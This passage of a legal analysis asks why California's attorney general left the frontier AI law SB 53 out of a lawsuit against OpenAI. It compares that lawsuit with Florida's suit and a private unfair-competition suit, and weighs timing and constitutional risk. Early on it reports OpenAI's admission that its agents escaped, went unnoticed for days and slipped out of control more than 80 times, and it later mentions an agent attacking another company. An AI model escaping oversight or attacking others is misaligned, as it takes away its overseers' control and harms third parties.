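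Bonta may also have left out a claim under SB 53 because he lacks evidence. Proving that OpenAI broke its framework depends on what happened inside the company, and the state says OpenAI has withheld many of the relevant records. Much of the case for nuisance and deception can begin with what OpenAI has already admitted: the agents escaped, it did not notice for days, and it lost control more than 80 times. Bonta could use the lawsuit to obtain the internal records and then decide whether they support an SB 53 claim.

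Incomplete records only partly explain why the state did not allege that OpenAI's internal policies included the framework. The state filed its complaint "based on information and belief", a standard phrase for allegations that a plaintiff expects to prove later. It accused OpenAI of breaking the policies on that basis, and could have alleged on the same basis that they included the framework.

The attorney general may still have left SB 53 out of the suit for fear that a court would strike it down. Adding the statute to a suit the state was bringing anyway would have cost relatively little. If the earlier invented example is changed to assume no extra litigation cost, and if the state could prove the violation, an ordinary SB 53 claim would be worth −$1.4 million to the state, so a cautious attorney general would leave it out. But a claim with strong facts, such as a false statement about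 catastrophic risk, would be worth $6.8 million. A careful attorney general who thought that OpenAI's assurances violated SB 53 would therefore have had good reason to include that claim.

Litigation risk does not easily explain why Bonta left out SB 53 entirely, unless he also doubted that the law covered the assurances. If he did, that doubt explains most of the decision by itself. Litigation risk would better explain a narrower choice, such as citing the law's ban on false statements but not its duty to publish risk summaries.

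In his quoted explanations for the suit, Bonta cites safety and accountability and never mentions the First Amendment. That is weak evidence about whether he doubts the law, since an attorney general with doubts would be unwise to voice them while companies were looking for ways to attack it. His conduct in the xAI case is better evidence. He refused to promise not to enforce another AI disclosure law, even though the refusal helped xAI continue its constitutional challenge.

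### Florida sued without a frontier law to protect

Florida sued OpenAI more than five months before California did. Florida is not one of the three states with a frontier AI disclosure law, so its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had no such law for a court to strike down. If he relied on much the same older laws as Bonta, then concern about a constitutional challenge is not needed to explain Bonta's choice of laws.

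Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued OpenAI in state court on June 1, 2026. The ten-count complaint also names Sam Altman personally. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists the state's legal theories as deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. The state wants penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times the maximum under California's Unfair Competition Law.

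The two cases concern different conduct. Florida accuses OpenAI of releasing ChatGPT despite warnings that it could harm users, and of hiding the danger. According to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026), the state also wants an order to stop OpenAI from collecting certain data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. California's case is mostly about experiments on models that the public could not use. A product liability claim suits a chatbot that harms its customers much better than an agent that attacks another company, which may be why California's caption does not cite product liability law.

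Almost any attorney general who thought an AI company had endangered people and lied about it would probably allege deception and public nuisance, the two shared theories. Private plaintiffs have also used the UCL. On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, advocacy groups filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. One of their lawyers is Matthew Platkin, who as New Jersey's attorney general brought the first cases under that state's gun law.

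The private suit is a weaker comparison than Florida's, because only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties and the groups had fewer laws to choose from. Florida's suit doesn't rule out that Bonta was being cautious, since two officials can choose the same laws for different reasons and Bonta had one more law to choose from than Uthmeier. The Florida suit does show that California's caption would look normal even if SB 53 faced no constitutional threat.

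### What the timing can and cannot show

Bonta sued a week after the Ninth Circuit's climate ruling and two days before the same court heard xAI's challenge to California's training data law. The climate ruling made SB 53's risk summaries look more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, so given the timing, his lawyers may have responded by choosing laws that were safer from one.

Bonta had been investigating since at least early September, and his lawyers had only a week to replace the legal basis of a major lawsuit. They could also have anticipated the climate ruling, since the court had blocked one of the two laws a year earlier. But that would explain caution throughout the year rather than a decision made in mid-November.

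The timing of the xAI argument is also weak evidence of how Bonta chose his claims. He sued OpenAI two days before the hearing, when it could not yet have given him any information about how the judges would rule. If he had wanted the Ninth Circuit's guidance first, he could have waited for its decision. First Amendment disputes over state technology laws were also so frequent that month that almost any filing date would have fallen near one. NetChoice, for example, sued New York on November 13, three days before Bonta sued OpenAI.

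The next stage of the case could be more informative, because a plaintiff in California can usually add claims to a complaint as evidence emerges. If OpenAI's records show a clear breach of its published framework and Bonta then cites SB 53, a lack of evidence or doubts about whether the law fit the case would explain why he had not relied on it earlier. If he still avoids the statute despite that proof, fear that a court would strike it down becomes a much better explanation.
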